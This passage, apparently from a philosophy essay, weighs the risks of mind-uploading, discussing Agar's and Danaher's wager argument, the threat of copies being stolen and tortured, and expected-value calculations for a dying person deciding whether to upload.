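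Agar answered in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), he conceded that the size of the risk matters but argued that it is large enough, because informed people disagree about whether machines can be conscious and no experiment can settle the question in advance. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, for instance, but he wouldn't bet his life on it for a small prize. Danaher objects that this bet only restates the wager, and he seems to be right. That leaves an ordinary calculation. With a 20% chance of death, uploading makes sense only if the gain is more than a quarter as large as the loss from dying. A healthy person with centuries ahead might well refuse on those terms, but Agar accepts that someone with a month to live has little to lose.

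He also advises against making a copy while keeping the brain, even though this seems to avoid the risk of death. He fears the copies would become more and more intelligent and stop treating ordinary humans as equals. Mind theft raises a different concern, which is what people might do to copies. His fear is also weaker in Hanson's world, where nobody can improve an em's mind very much.

A person cannot both be killed by uploading and be tortured by a thief afterwards. If Searle is right, the upload is a machine without consciousness, and no thief can make it suffer. A thief can torture the person only if they survive uploading, as Kurzweil believes they would. The risk of theft therefore makes survival, the outcome Agar counts as a win, less attractive to the dying as well as the healthy.

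Suppose a dying woman is sure that she would survive as an em and expects a thousand good years. She puts the chance of capture at 9.5% and thinks that one year of torture would cancel out a hundred good years. If the thief would hold one captive for a year, the expected harm equals the loss of 9.5 good years, and she should upload. If he would hold a thousand captives for a year, it equals the loss of 9,500, and she should refuse, provided she ought to fear for all thousand as she would for herself. Parfit's view suggests that she should, but it isn't obvious that selfish fear adds up like this. If she thinks that no number of good years could make up for torture, she would refuse at any risk above zero. But Levy's objection also applies to her, because an ordinary human life carries some risk of torture too.
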